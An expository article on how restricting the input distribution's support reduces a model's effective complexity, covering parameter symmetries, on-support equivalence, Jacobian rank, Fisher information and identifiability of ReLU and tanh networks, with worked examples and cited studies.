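# How the support of the input distribution changes a model's effective complexity

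## What is effective complexity, and why can it depend on the inputs?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights on the connections between units. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Effective complexity is a loose term for how much of this adjustability affects the outputs. Some of it usually has no effect, because several parameters can change the formula in the same way. More of it has no effect when the inputs are restricted. If every input lies in a narrow range or obeys some fixed relation, two parameter settings can define quite different functions and still give the same outputs on every input the model receives.

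θ denotes the full list of parameters, and f_θ(x) is the model's output on an input x. The parameter-to-function map sends each setting θ to the function f_θ. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call it the realization map and point out that it usually sends many settings to the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and any bias while halving its outgoing weights. A change of parameters that leaves the function the same on all inputs is called a symmetry.

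The input distribution is the probability distribution from which the model's inputs, such as photographs, sentences or measurements, are drawn. Its support is the smallest closed set of inputs that has probability one. A point belongs to the support exactly when every neighbourhood of the point has positive probability. For example, the support of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the interval from 0 to 1, and the support of a normal distribution is the whole line, even if its variance is tiny. Two parameter settings are on-support equivalent when they give the same output on every input in the support, even if their outputs differ elsewhere. Settings related by a symmetry are always on-support equivalent, but settings can also be on-support equivalent without being related by a symmetry, and often many are.

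### Why a parameter count misleads

The number of parameters in a model is an obvious but unreliable measure of its complexity. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, give the example of a predictor whose output is the sum of its parameters. Even if it has a thousand parameters, only their sum affects the output. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity in general, because complexity depends on how the parameters control the function.

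Symmetries explain little of the excess in ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the maximum number of independent directions in which the function can change, over all parameter settings and choices of inputs, is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with 10,000 parameters and 100 hidden units therefore has at most 9,900 such directions. Any larger reduction has to come from the particular parameter setting or from the inputs.

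Although the parameter count overstates the number of independent directions, it is not an upper bound on every measure of complexity. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) note in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows like the number of parameters times the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. A deep network's VC dimension can therefore be well above its parameter count.

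### A predictor with two weights

Let the model be f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and suppose that every input has x1 = x2, perhaps because someone recorded the same measurement twice. On an input (t, t) the output is (w1 + w2)·t, so the data can determine only the sum w1 + w2, and the model effectively has one parameter instead of two. If the right sum is 3, the weight pairs (3, 0), (1, 2) and (100, −97) all fit perfectly.

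The three weight pairs give the same output only on the line x1 = x2. On the input (1, −1), the output is w1 − w2, which the data do not determine, and the three pairs give 3, −1 and 197. Collecting more inputs on the line does not help, because each one constrains only the sum w1 + w2.

Adding some amount to w1 and subtracting it from w2 is not a symmetry, since it changes the function. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a transformation that preserves the output on a given batch of inputs but may change it on others. A quantity is identifiable if the outputs on a given set of inputs determine it up to symmetries. Both weights are identifiable when the inputs come from the whole plane, but only their sum is identifiable when the inputs come from the line.

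### The Jacobian and the Fisher information matrix

In a linear model one can see by eye which changes leave the outputs alone. For other models the tool is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities with one row for each input (or, if the model has several outputs, for each output on each input) and one column for each parameter:

J_iμ = ∂f_θ(x_i) / ∂θ_μ.

The entry of J in row i and column μ is the rate at which the output on input x_i changes as parameter μ changes. A small change δ in the parameters changes the outputs by approximately Jδ. The rank of J, the batch functional dimension, is the number of independent ways the outputs on these inputs can change, to first order. In the two-weight example, the row for the input (t, t) is (t, t), so all rows are multiples of (1, 1) and the rank is 1.

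Rank treats a change as either detectable or not. The Fisher information matrix F adds how strongly the data constrain it. If the observations equal the model's output plus independent normal noise of variance σ², then

F = JᵀJ / σ²,

and δᵀFδ is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs, in units of the noise variance. For models that output probabilities the general definition uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, and ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard it is to tell the predictions at θ from those at θ + δ. In the two-weight example F is Σt²/σ² times the matrix whose four entries are all 1. Its eigenvalue is 2Σt²/σ² in the direction (1, 1), which changes the sum of the weights, and exactly zero in the direction (1, −1).

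*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) calls directions with large Fisher information stiff and those with very small Fisher information sloppy. Its standard illustration is a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown decay rates. An observer who sees only the total learns almost nothing about any single rate, because a slower decay in one term can make up for a faster one in another, but the data still determine certain combinations of the rates. The paper also warns that the size of the Fisher information depends on the parameters' units, so calling a direction "small" requires a scale. For example, expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz multiplies a row and a column of the Fisher information matrix by 1,000, which changes its eigenvalues but not its rank or the model's predictions.

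### Exact and approximate equivalence

On-support equivalence depends only on the support, not on how probability is spread within it. If two settings define continuous functions that differ at some point of the support, the functions also differ throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. This neighbourhood has positive probability, so with enough data an input will land there. If the functions agree on all of the support, no data can distinguish them.

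In practice, outputs are noisy and data are limited, so two settings count as approximately equivalent when their outputs on the support differ by less than the noise or a stated tolerance. This difference is usually averaged over the input distribution, so it also depends on how probability is spread over the support.

Suppose the inputs in the two-weight example form a thin cloud around the line x1 = x2 instead of lying exactly on it. Let x1 = s + d and x2 = s − d, where s and d are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 0.01. The output is then (w1 + w2)·s + (w1 − w2)·d. The support is the entire plane, so no two different weight pairs are on-support equivalent, and both weights are identifiable. But with 100 inputs and noise of variance 1, the standard error is about 0.1 for w1 + w2 and about 10 for w1 − w2. Reducing the second standard error to 0.1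 would take a million inputs.

Bulso, Marsili and Roudi (2019), in *On the complexity of logistic regression models*, solved a close relative of this example exactly. Their model turns w1·x1 + w2·x2 into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and each input is either +1 or −1. They measure complexity by integrating the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix over all weights, which amounts to counting the distinguishable probability distributions that the model can represent. With ν for the frequency with which the two inputs share a sign, the result is

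π²·√(ν(1 − ν)).

The complexity is zero at ν = 1, where the inputs are always equal, and peaks at π²/2, or about 4.93, when their signs agree half the time. If the signs differ in one observation in 10,000, both weights are formally identifiable, but the complexity is only about 0.10, a fiftieth of the maximum.

The gap widens with more inputs. For a model with eight weights, Bulso and colleagues find a complexity of π⁸/8⁴ when the data contain only eight linearly independent input patterns in equal proportion. When all 256 patterns are equally common, their simulations give roughly π⁸/8, about 512 times as much, even though all eight weights are identifiable in both cases.

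### Three ways in which inputs can fall short

A bounded range, a lower-dimensional set and a finite sample all hide parameters, but by different means.

With a bounded range, the inputs may vary in every direction but never go far enough to expose some part of the model. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units,

v1·max(0, w1·x + b1) + v2·max(0, w2·x + b2),

with all w and b positive and x always between 0 and 1. Both units stay switched on, and the output is the straight line (v1w1 + v2w2)·x + (v1b1 + v2b2). Of six parameters, the data see two combinations. The rescaling symmetry accounts for two of the missing four, and the narrow range for the rest: at sufficiently negative x the units would switch off, one after the other, and the two bends in the function would give them away. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural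 networks*, state the general case. However large a ReLU network is, if all its units stay in their linear region on every valid input, its effective complexity is that of a linear model.

Polynomials have no switching points that could lie outside the input range. Two polynomials that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere, so a narrow range can make different polynomials hard to tell apart but never exactly equivalent. For example, when inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 1 to the coefficient of x¹⁰ changes the output by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

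The line x1 = x2 is a lower-dimensional set that may extend to infinity, but its points don't vary in the direction perpendicular to the line. Similarly, a pixel that is black in every image has no variation. Its weight always multiplies zero, so it can take any value without changing the output.

A finite sample limits how many parameters the data can determine, even when the inputs come from the whole space. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a Bayesian linear model with k parameters and n < k observations, the data leave the prior uncertainty unchanged in k − n directions, so they determine at most n parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) reaches a matching conclusion for least-squares regression with more features than observations. The usual solution, which has the smallest weights, is identical to an ordinary fit with n coefficients on n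 features built from the inputs. More observations remove this limit, whereas ten thousand more inputs from the line x1 = x2 still determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Agreement on a sample is a weaker condition than on-support equivalence, because two functions can match at every training input and differ elsewhere on the support.

### One name for several quantities

"Effective complexity" has no agreed definition, and the proposed definitions measure different things. The table applies several of them to the two-weight predictor, first with inputs exactly on the line and then with inputs from the thin cloud. Where a definition depends on the number of inputs or the noise, the table uses 100 inputs and noise of variance 1.

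| Quantity | Inputs on the line | Inputs in the thin cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2 | 2 |
| Rank of the Jacobian | 1 | 2 |
| Effective dimension (threshold 1) | about 1.00 | about 1.01 |
| Learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1 |
| VC dimension of the output's sign | 1 | 2 |

The effective dimension counts the directions that the data determine more precisely than a chosen threshold. The learning coefficient is the exponent with which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero, and in a model this simple each visible direction contributes one half. When the inputs lie on the line, one direction is lost and every measure except the raw count falls. In the thin cloud, the rank, the learning coefficient and the VC dimension count the second direction in full, while the effective dimension gives it almost no weight. The effective dimension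 is more useful to someone with 100 observations, but the other three are more useful when data are unlimited.

Other papers use the phrase differently. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) uses it only for the complexity of the function at specific parameter values, as opposed to what the architecture could express. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines "effective model complexity", for a given training procedure and data distribution, as the largest number of samples on which the procedure reaches, on average, a training error of about zero. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, score complexity as one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the model's feature vectors for pairs of random inputs. A linear model's feature vectors are the inputs themselves, so the two-weight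 predictor scores zero on the line, where all inputs are parallel, and one half on a round normal cloud. Allerbo and Schön also prove that, for two common families of kernel models, the score rises with both the dimension and the variance of normally distributed inputs.

Estimates of effective complexity can disagree even when they share a definition. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) fitted small networks with one hidden layer to yes-or-no outcomes. They estimated the effective number of parameters both from the sensitivity of the fitted values to changes in the observed outcomes and from cross-validation. The two estimates were close only when the fitted model described the data adequately, and could otherwise differ substantially. Even for a single trained model, the same measure can differ between sets of inputs. Curth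 and colleagues found that models that fit their training data perfectly tend to use a different effective number of parameters on unseen inputs than on their training inputs.

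## When do two parameter settings agree on all the data but differ elsewhere?

Two parameter settings that agree on the support but differ elsewhere are on-support equivalent, but no symmetry connects them. Whether a model has such pairs depends on the kind of function it computes and the shape of the support.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues classifies parameter changes by the inputs on which they preserve the output. A functional symmetry is a group of transformations (changes that can be combined and undone) that preserve the output on every input: f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every transformation g, parameter setting θ and input x. Permutations and rescalings are examples. A data-dependent symmetry preserves the output on a given batch of inputs, and its transformations may depend on that batch. A distribution symmetry preserves only an average over the input distribution, such as the mean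 output or the mean loss.

Two parameter settings can have the same average output but differ widely on individual inputs. Suppose the inputs have mean (1, 1) and the model is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The weight pairs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have mean output 3, but on the input (2, 0) they give 6 and 0. On-support equivalence requires the same output on every input in the support, so it is stricter than equal mean output but looser than functional symmetry, which requires the same output on every possible input. On-support equivalent settings have the same expected loss under any loss function, but settings with the same expected loss may disagree on individual inputs.

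### Linear models

A linear model outputs w·x, the sum of the entries of x weighted by w. Two weight vectors w and w′ agree on the support exactly when (w − w′)·x = 0 for every x in it. The difference w − w′ is then also orthogonal to every weighted sum of those x, and so to the whole span of the support. If the model has p weights and the span has dimension r, the weight vectors that agree with w on the support form an affine subspace of dimension p − r.

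Suppose a linear model predicts crop yield from the fractions of sand, silt and clay in the soil, plus an intercept. The three fractions always sum to 1, so adding 10 to each of their weights and subtracting 10 from the intercept changes no prediction. But if someone mistakenly enters fractions that sum to 1.1, the predictions of the two versions differ by 1.

In a linear model, two different weight vectors cannot agree on every input in an open set, even if the set covers only a narrow range. Any open set contains p linearly independent vectors, where p is the input dimension, so it spans the whole space and the outputs on it determine the weight vector w.

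The same test works for models that are linear in their weights but not in their inputs, such as polynomials, once we replace x with the list of terms that the weights multiply. Whether a support identifies the weights therefore depends on the model as well as the support. For example, the points of the unit circle x1² + x2² = 1 span the plane, so they identify both weights of w1·x1 + w2·x2, but they do not identify the weights of w0 + w1·x1² + w2·x2². In the second model, the settings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give 1 everywhere on the circle, but at the point (2, 0) they give 1 and 4.

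### ReLU networks on a limited range

A unit ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has a kink where w·x + b = 0. The kink is a point in one dimension, a line in two, and a hyperplane in general. If all the inputs lie on one side of it, the unit is either always off or always linear on the data. For inputs within distance R of the origin, w·x + b stays between b − R‖w‖ and b + R‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The unit is therefore always off on these inputs if b ≤ −R‖w‖ and always linear if b ≥ R‖w‖.

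Compare two functions of a single input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 2).

The functions f and g are two settings of the same network with two hidden units. The second unit's outgoing weight is 0 in f and 5 in g. For every x up to 2, the extra term in g is zero, so f and g agree. At x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 3 + 5 = 8. If every input is at most 2, f and g fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is.

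The 5 and the kink at 2 are one choice among many. A unit v·ReLU(wx + b) with w > 0 outputs zero on all the data as long as its kink, at x = −b/w, is at 2 or beyond. Within those constraints, v, w and b can vary freely, and the difference at x = 3 can take any value.

Units that are always linear affect the output on the data only in combination, like the two switched-on units in the earlier example. With q such units, n inputs and one output, q(n + 2) parameters determine only the n + 1 coefficients of a linear function, so ten units with 20 inputs have 220 parameters but produce only 21 coefficients. On the data, these units behave like a two-layer linear network. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that multiplying such a network's first-layer weights and biases by any invertible matrix, and its second-layer weights by the inverse, leaves the output unchanged. The same is true of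 always-linear ReLU units on the support, provided that the resulting units are also always linear there. Elsewhere in the input space, this transformation usually changes the function.

Two parameter settings can agree on an unbounded range of inputs and still differ elsewhere. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give the example ReLU(x + a) − a with a > 0. It equals x for every x ≥ 1, whatever the value of a. At x = −3, however, a = 1 gives −1 and a = 5 gives −3.

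Two parameter settings that agree on all the data can differ in a gap between inputs as well as beyond their range, because functions with different kinks inside the gap can match on both sides of it. Suppose the inputs are either at most 1 or at least 3, and compare ReLU(x − 2) with ½·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ½·ReLU(x − 2.5). Both are zero up to 1 and equal x − 2 from 3 onwards, but at x = 2 the first is 0 and the second is 0.25.

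Deeper networks have more ways for parameters to have no effect. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several that occur even when the inputs range over the whole space. A unit in a later layer may never switch on, for instance because its incoming weights and bias are all negative while the layer before it outputs no negative numbers. Two units in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. A later unit may also be off wherever an earlier unit's kink would otherwise affect its output. These conditions all depend on the values that reach a unit, and restricting the inputs leaves fewer such values, so parameters that matter on the whole space can lose their effect on the support.

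As a result, a kink can run straight through the data and still be invisible. Take two inputs, x between −1 and 3 and y between −1 and 4, and compare

ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 5) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(y) − 5.5).

For x ≥ 0, the sums inside the outer ReLU are equal. For x < 0, ReLU(y) is at most 4 on the rectangle, so both sums are at most −1 and both outputs are zero. The functions therefore agree on the whole rectangle, although one has a first-layer kink at x = 0 and the other at x = −0.5. At (−1, 6), outside the rectangle, their outputs are 1 and 0.5.

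### Tanh and other analytic networks

A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals the sum of a convergent power series. Tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU are all analytic. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic too, so a network with any of these activations is an analytic function of its inputs. By the identity theorem, two analytic functions that agree on a nonempty open set of inputs agree on the whole input space. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks in general, because ReLU is not analytic at its kink. For example, ReLU(x − 2) equals the zero function for x ≤ 2 but differs from it for x > 2.

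To prove this, let h be the difference between the two functions, and let A be the set of points where h and all its partial derivatives are zero.

1. A contains the open set on which the functions agree, so it is not empty.
2. A is closed, because h and its derivatives are continuous.
3. A is open. At any point of A all the coefficients of the power series for h are zero, so h is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the point, and the whole neighbourhood belongs to A.
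4. The input space is connected, which means that its only nonempty subset that is both open and closed is the space itself. So A is the whole space and h is zero everywhere.

Tanh networks are analytic, so if the support contains an open set, two networks that agree on it are the same function. Shrinking the input range from [−100, 100] to [−0.001, 0.001] therefore creates no new exact equivalence. For a one-dimensional input, agreement at infinitely many points in a bounded interval is enough, because those points must accumulate somewhere, which the zeros of a nonzero analytic function of one variable cannot do.

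The remaining settings define the same function on all inputs. In *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, Feng and Simon (2019) study tanh networks on a bounded support that contains an open set, and call two settings equivalent if their outputs agree on that support. Using a 1994 theorem by Charles Fefferman, they state that a generic setting is equivalent only to those obtained by permuting the hidden units within a layer or flipping their signs. Flipping a tanh unit's sign means multiplying its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights by −1, which leaves the network's output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Roughly, a setting is generic if no hidden unit has only zeros as incoming weights and no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights up to sign. A layer of m units allows 2^m·m! combinations of flips and permutations,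 or 384 for four units. The resulting settings are isolated points in parameter space, whereas the ReLU settings that agree for x ≤ 2 fill a region.

As with polynomials, a narrow range can still make the differences too small to detect. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, tanh(x) and 2·tanh(x/2) differ by at most about 0.00025, but at x = 3 they differ by 0.82.

A lower-dimensional support contains no open set, so the identity theorem does not apply and exact equivalences can appear. Suppose the support lies in a hyperplane, so that u·x = c for every input, with a fixed vector u and number c. Then for any number t

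(w + tu)·x + (b − tc) = w·x + b

on the support. A first-layer unit's weights and bias can thus move along a line without changing the unit's value on any input in the support. For example, tanh(x1) and tanh(2·x1 − x2) agree wherever x1 = x2, but at (0, 1) they give 0 and −0.76. The argument applies to each first-layer unit separately and works for every activation function. If the inputs obey r independent relations of this kind, a network with H first-layer units has H·r directions of exact equivalence. Three pixels that are black in every image give a network with 100 such units 300 of them.

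The same algebra applies inside a network, with a hidden layer's outputs in place of x. For ReLU units, Grigsby and colleagues prove a stronger result. Subject to two technical conditions, the next unit's weights and bias are undetermined even if only the outputs that turn it on lie in a single hyperplane. A curved support such as a circle in the plane does not lie in any hyperplane (here, a line), and it may or may not create equivalences, as the two models on the unit circle illustrate.

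### Finite samples

Digital inputs never fill an open set, because there are only finitely many 8-bit images of a given size and finitely many texts of a given length. There are usually so many, though, that a continuous support is the better idealization. A training sample is much smaller, and the identity theorem does not apply to it.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give an explicit family of parameter changes that preserve a network's outputs on a finite set of inputs. Their network has one layer of H hidden units, n input coordinates, m outputs and no biases. The k fixed inputs are the columns of a matrix X. If V holds the incoming weights, U the outgoing weights and σ is a smooth activation function, the outputs are

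Y = U·σ(VX).

The matrix σ(VX) has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. The construction requires more hidden units than inputs, H > k, and a set B of k units whose rows form an invertible matrix Z_B.

1. Keep the incoming weights of the k units in B.
2. Change the incoming and outgoing weights of the other H − k units in any way at all. Let Z_C′ be the new values of these units on the k inputs and U_C′ their new outgoing weights.
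3. Give the units in B the outgoing weights U_B′ = (Y − U_C′·Z_C′)·Z_B⁻¹.

The new output is U_B′·Z_B + U_C′·Z_C′ = Y − U_C′·Z_C′ + U_C′·Z_C′ = Y, the same as before. Each of the H − k units has n incoming and m outgoing weights, so the family has (H − k)(m + n) dimensions. Making two changes in turn has the same effect as making their sum, so the changes form a group and the family is a data-dependent symmetry.

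For 20 inputs of 10 coordinates each, a network with 100 hidden units and one output has 100 × 11 = 1,100 parameters. The family varies them along 80 × 11 = 880 dimensions. The incoming weights of the units in B can also change as long as Z_B stays invertible, which gives a total of 1,080 dimensions along which all 20 outputs stay the same. Fixing the 20 outputs therefore removes only 20 dimensions, one per output.

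Two parameter settings of a network with two sigmoid units can agree at a single input and differ elsewhere. Suppose the data contain only x = 1 and the output is u1·σ(v1·x) + u2·σ(v2·x). With u1 = u2 = 1 and v1 = v2 = 0, the output is 1 for every x, since σ(0) = 0.5. Raising v2 to 2 increases the second unit's value at x = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.881, and lowering u1 to about 0.238 cancels the increase. The output is still 1 at x = 1, but it drops to about 0.238 at x = −1. Because the sigmoid is analytic, the two settings would have to agree everywhere if they agreed on an interval, but agreement at one point does not guarantee this.

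Zhao and colleagues also trained a neural network to find transformations of this kind without giving it the formula. They applied the learned transformations, froze the resulting weights and measured how much the outputs changed, both on the inputs they had held fixed and on newly sampled ones. The table gives the errors as percentages of a typical output size. Each value is the median, over five training runs, of the 95th-percentile error.

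| Network | Inputs held fixed | Error on those inputs | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.0045% | 11.1% |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.011% | 1.13% |
| Tanh | 24 | 0.081% | 0.36% |
| GELU | 24 | 0.092% | 0.55% |

With one fixed input, the error on new inputs is about 2,500 times as large as on the fixed one. In the tanh and GELU networks, which have two hidden layers of 16 units, it is four to six times as large. The number of fixed inputs cannot explain all of this difference, because the median size of the parameter changes also varies, from 12% in the first row to 6% in the second and 1.5% in the last two. The small errors on the fixed inputs come from imperfect learning, since the formula is exact. The new inputs come from the same distribution as the fixed ones, so the outputs already change within the support.

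The team then applied the method to Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. In one layer's feedforward block, they changed a single hidden unit's incoming weights and bias, then adjusted the outgoing weights of 16 other units to cancel the effect on a fixed 16-token stretch of text. The rest of the model depends on these weights only through the block's output, so preserving that output on the 16 tokens also preserves the model's predictions there. The edit changed the selected weights by a median of 0.069%. The model's outputs on the 16 tokens drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Without the adjustment to the 16 other units, the drift was 49 times larger, even though the total change to the weights was smaller.

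On passages from other articles, the same edited weights produced a drift about 15 times as large as on the protected text, but still only about 0.002% of the size of the outputs. The experiment therefore shows that the cancellation works in a pretrained transformer, but the edits were too small to make the model behave noticeably differently on other text.

### When agreement on a domain forces agreement everywhere

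For ReLU networks no identity theorem is available, but Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a substitute. They consider two networks with the same number of layers and the same number of units in each layer, and a set Ω of inputs on which the two agree. Both networks must satisfy four conditions at every hidden layer:

1. **Rank.** No unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of those of the other units in the layer. A layer can therefore be no wider than the one before it.
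2. **Kinks inside the domain.** Each unit's kink passes through the interior of the set of values that the layer receives from inputs in Ω.
3. **Visible kinks.** Wherever values from Ω reach a unit's kink, the later layers give that unit's output a nonzero coefficient, so the kink shows in the network's output.
4. **No imitations.** The kinks of later layers, traced back to the values that the layer receives, do not cover the whole part of any hyperplane that lies inside the domain.

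If the two networks agree on Ω, then their parameters are the same up to permuting hidden units and rescaling them by positive factors. These changes do not change a network's output, so the two networks agree on every input.

The proof recovers the layers one at a time. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, and the boundaries between the pieces are the kinks of its units. A first-layer kink is a complete hyperplane, whereas a later unit's kink typically bends where it crosses the kink of an earlier unit. Under the four conditions, the complete hyperplanes visible in Ω are exactly the first-layer kinks, and their positions determine the first layer's weights and biases up to scale. Once the first layer is known, the same argument applies to the rest of the network.

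The rank condition excludes cases where reversing the signs of incoming weights changes the parameters but not the function. Suppose three units have no biases, the same outgoing weight, and incoming weight vectors that sum to zero. Reversing the signs of all three vectors leaves the output unchanged on every input, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three values of z sum to zero.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when each of their four conditions fails. In three of the examples, the two networks coincide everywhere, as they do here. Their networks agree on the domain and differ elsewhere only when a kink lies outside the domain, as with ReLU(x + a) − a for x ≥ 1. Having the kinks inside the domain is not enough to rule this out. The two functions with first-layer kinks at x = 0 and x = −0.5 satisfy both the rank condition and the condition on kinks inside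 the domain, yet they differ at (−1, 6) because the later unit is off along those kinks, so the kinks don't appear in the output.

Suppose a network that satisfies the theorem's conditions generates the target outputs without noise, Ω lies within the support, and the loss is zero only for a correct output. Then any other network that satisfies the conditions has a positive expected loss, unless it is a permuted and rescaled copy of the first. So if training finds a network that satisfies the conditions and fits perfectly on the support, its outputs are correct on all inputs.

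But the conditions are strict. They exclude every network with a hidden layer wider than its input. They also require Ω to have an interior, which rules out finite samples and lower-dimensional supports. Every unit's kink must cross the region the data cover, so the theorem is least likely to apply when the inputs come from a narrow range.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The function ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 2) violates the rank condition because it has two hidden units but only one input. Yet if the inputs cover the interval from −1 to 4, any network with two hidden units that agrees with the function there agrees with it everywhere. Such a network has at most two kinks, and they must be at 0 and 2 to match the function. It has no kinks outside the interval, so it continues along the same straight lines.

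The theorem also assumes exact agreement. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier result for networks of any depth with at least three units in the first hidden layer. Every such architecture has a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero uniformly while their parameters grow without limit, whichever equivalent parameters one chooses. Two functions can therefore be almost identical even though no symmetry brings their parameters close together.

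## How many independent parameter changes can the data detect?

In many of the examples so far, the equivalent parameter settings formed continuous families. The number of independent directions in such a family measures how redundant the parameters are on the data, and we can compute it from the rank of the Jacobian.

### Batch and full functional dimension

*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two quantities that this section uses. For a network with D parameters and m outputs, the batch functional dimension at a parameter setting θ is the rank of the Jacobian of the network's outputs on a batch of n inputs with respect to its parameters. This rank is at most the smaller of D and nm. The full functional dimension at θ is the largest such rank over batches of any size.

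D minus the rank is the number of independent parameter changes that have no first-order effect on the outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, for almost every θ, the nearby settings with exactly the same outputs on the batch form a smooth surface of this dimension, and these changes are its tangent directions. A ReLU network with 25,000 parameters and a batch rank of 20,000 would therefore lie on a 5,000-dimensional surface of settings that agree on every input in the batch.

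Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes the Jacobian. Training applies it to the loss, whereas here one applies it to a single output at a time:

1. Run an input through the network and store the value h_u of every unit u.
2. Choose one output. Give it an error signal of 1 and the other outputs a signal of 0.
3. Pass the signals backwards. Each unit's signal e_u is the weighted sum of the signals of the units it feeds, or zero if the unit is off.
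4. The derivative of the chosen output with respect to the weight from u to v is h_u·e_v, and the derivative with respect to v's bias is e_v. These numbers form one row of the Jacobian.
5. Repeat for every output and every input, stack the rows and compute the rank.

By the formula in step 4, a weight has no effect on the output for a given input if the hidden unit at either end of it is off. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that, for large networks, computing the rank takes longer than building the matrix.

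### A network with one hidden unit

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the network f(x) = b·ReLU(ax + c) + d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = −0.5 and d = 0, the function is flat up to x = 0.5 and has slope 2 beyond it. When the unit is on, the derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d are bx, ax + c, b and 1. When it is off, only the derivative with respect to d is nonzero.

| Input | Unit | a | b | c | d |
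|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | on | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | on | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | on | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

The inputs 0, 1 and 2 reach both linear pieces of the function. Their three rows are independent, so the rank is 3. The only direction with no effect is (1, −2, −0.5, 0), which scales a and c up by the same factor and scales b down. This is the rescaling symmetry, which leaves the output unchanged at every input, so the full functional dimension is also 3.

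The inputs 1, 2 and 3 all lie on the sloping piece. The row for 3 is twice the row for 2 minus the row for 1, so the rank drops to 2. Raising c by a small amount t and lowering d by 2t now leaves the outputs at these inputs unchanged, which makes (0, 0, 1, −2) a new direction without effect. With t = 0.25, however, the output at x = 0 falls from 0 to −0.5. If every input lay on the flat piece, the rank would be 1, because only d would affect the output.

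A thousand more inputs on the sloping piece would leave the rank at 2. On any one piece of a ReLU network, the output is an affine function of x (linear plus a constant), and so is each row of the Jacobian. Once the batch contains n₀ + 1 inputs in general position in a piece, where n₀ is the input dimension, the rows for any other input in that piece are linear combinations of the rows already present. A piece can therefore contribute at most m(n₀ + 1) to the rank, where m is the number of outputs. For images of 784 pixels and ten outputs, the limit is 7,850 per piece, even if the network has a million parameters.

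For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the typical rank on a single piece. If r hidden units are on, and r is no larger than the number of inputs n₀ or outputs n₂, the rank is r(n₀ + n₂) − r². With ten inputs, ten outputs and four hidden units, all on, the network has 80 parameters but a rank of 64. The other 16 directions are lost because the network is linear on a single piece, so inserting an invertible 4 × 4 matrix and its inverse between the layers doesn't change the output. Inputs spread over all the pieces would typically recover 12 of the 16, leaving only the rescalings of the four hidden units.

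### Why the activation pattern fixes the rank

The activation pattern of a batch records which hidden units are on for each input. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, for a fixed batch, the pattern determines the rank at all parameter settings except a set of volume zero.

While the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so the outputs (before any final nonlinearity) and the entries of the Jacobian are polynomials in the weights and biases. A matrix has rank at least r exactly when some r × r submatrix has a nonzero determinant. That determinant is also a polynomial in the parameters, and a polynomial that is not identically zero equals zero only on a set of volume zero. So the Jacobian has the highest rank possible under a pattern almost everywhere in the region of parameter space with that pattern. An exception is b = 0 in the one-unit network,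 which lowers the rank on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 from 3 to 2 without changing the pattern.

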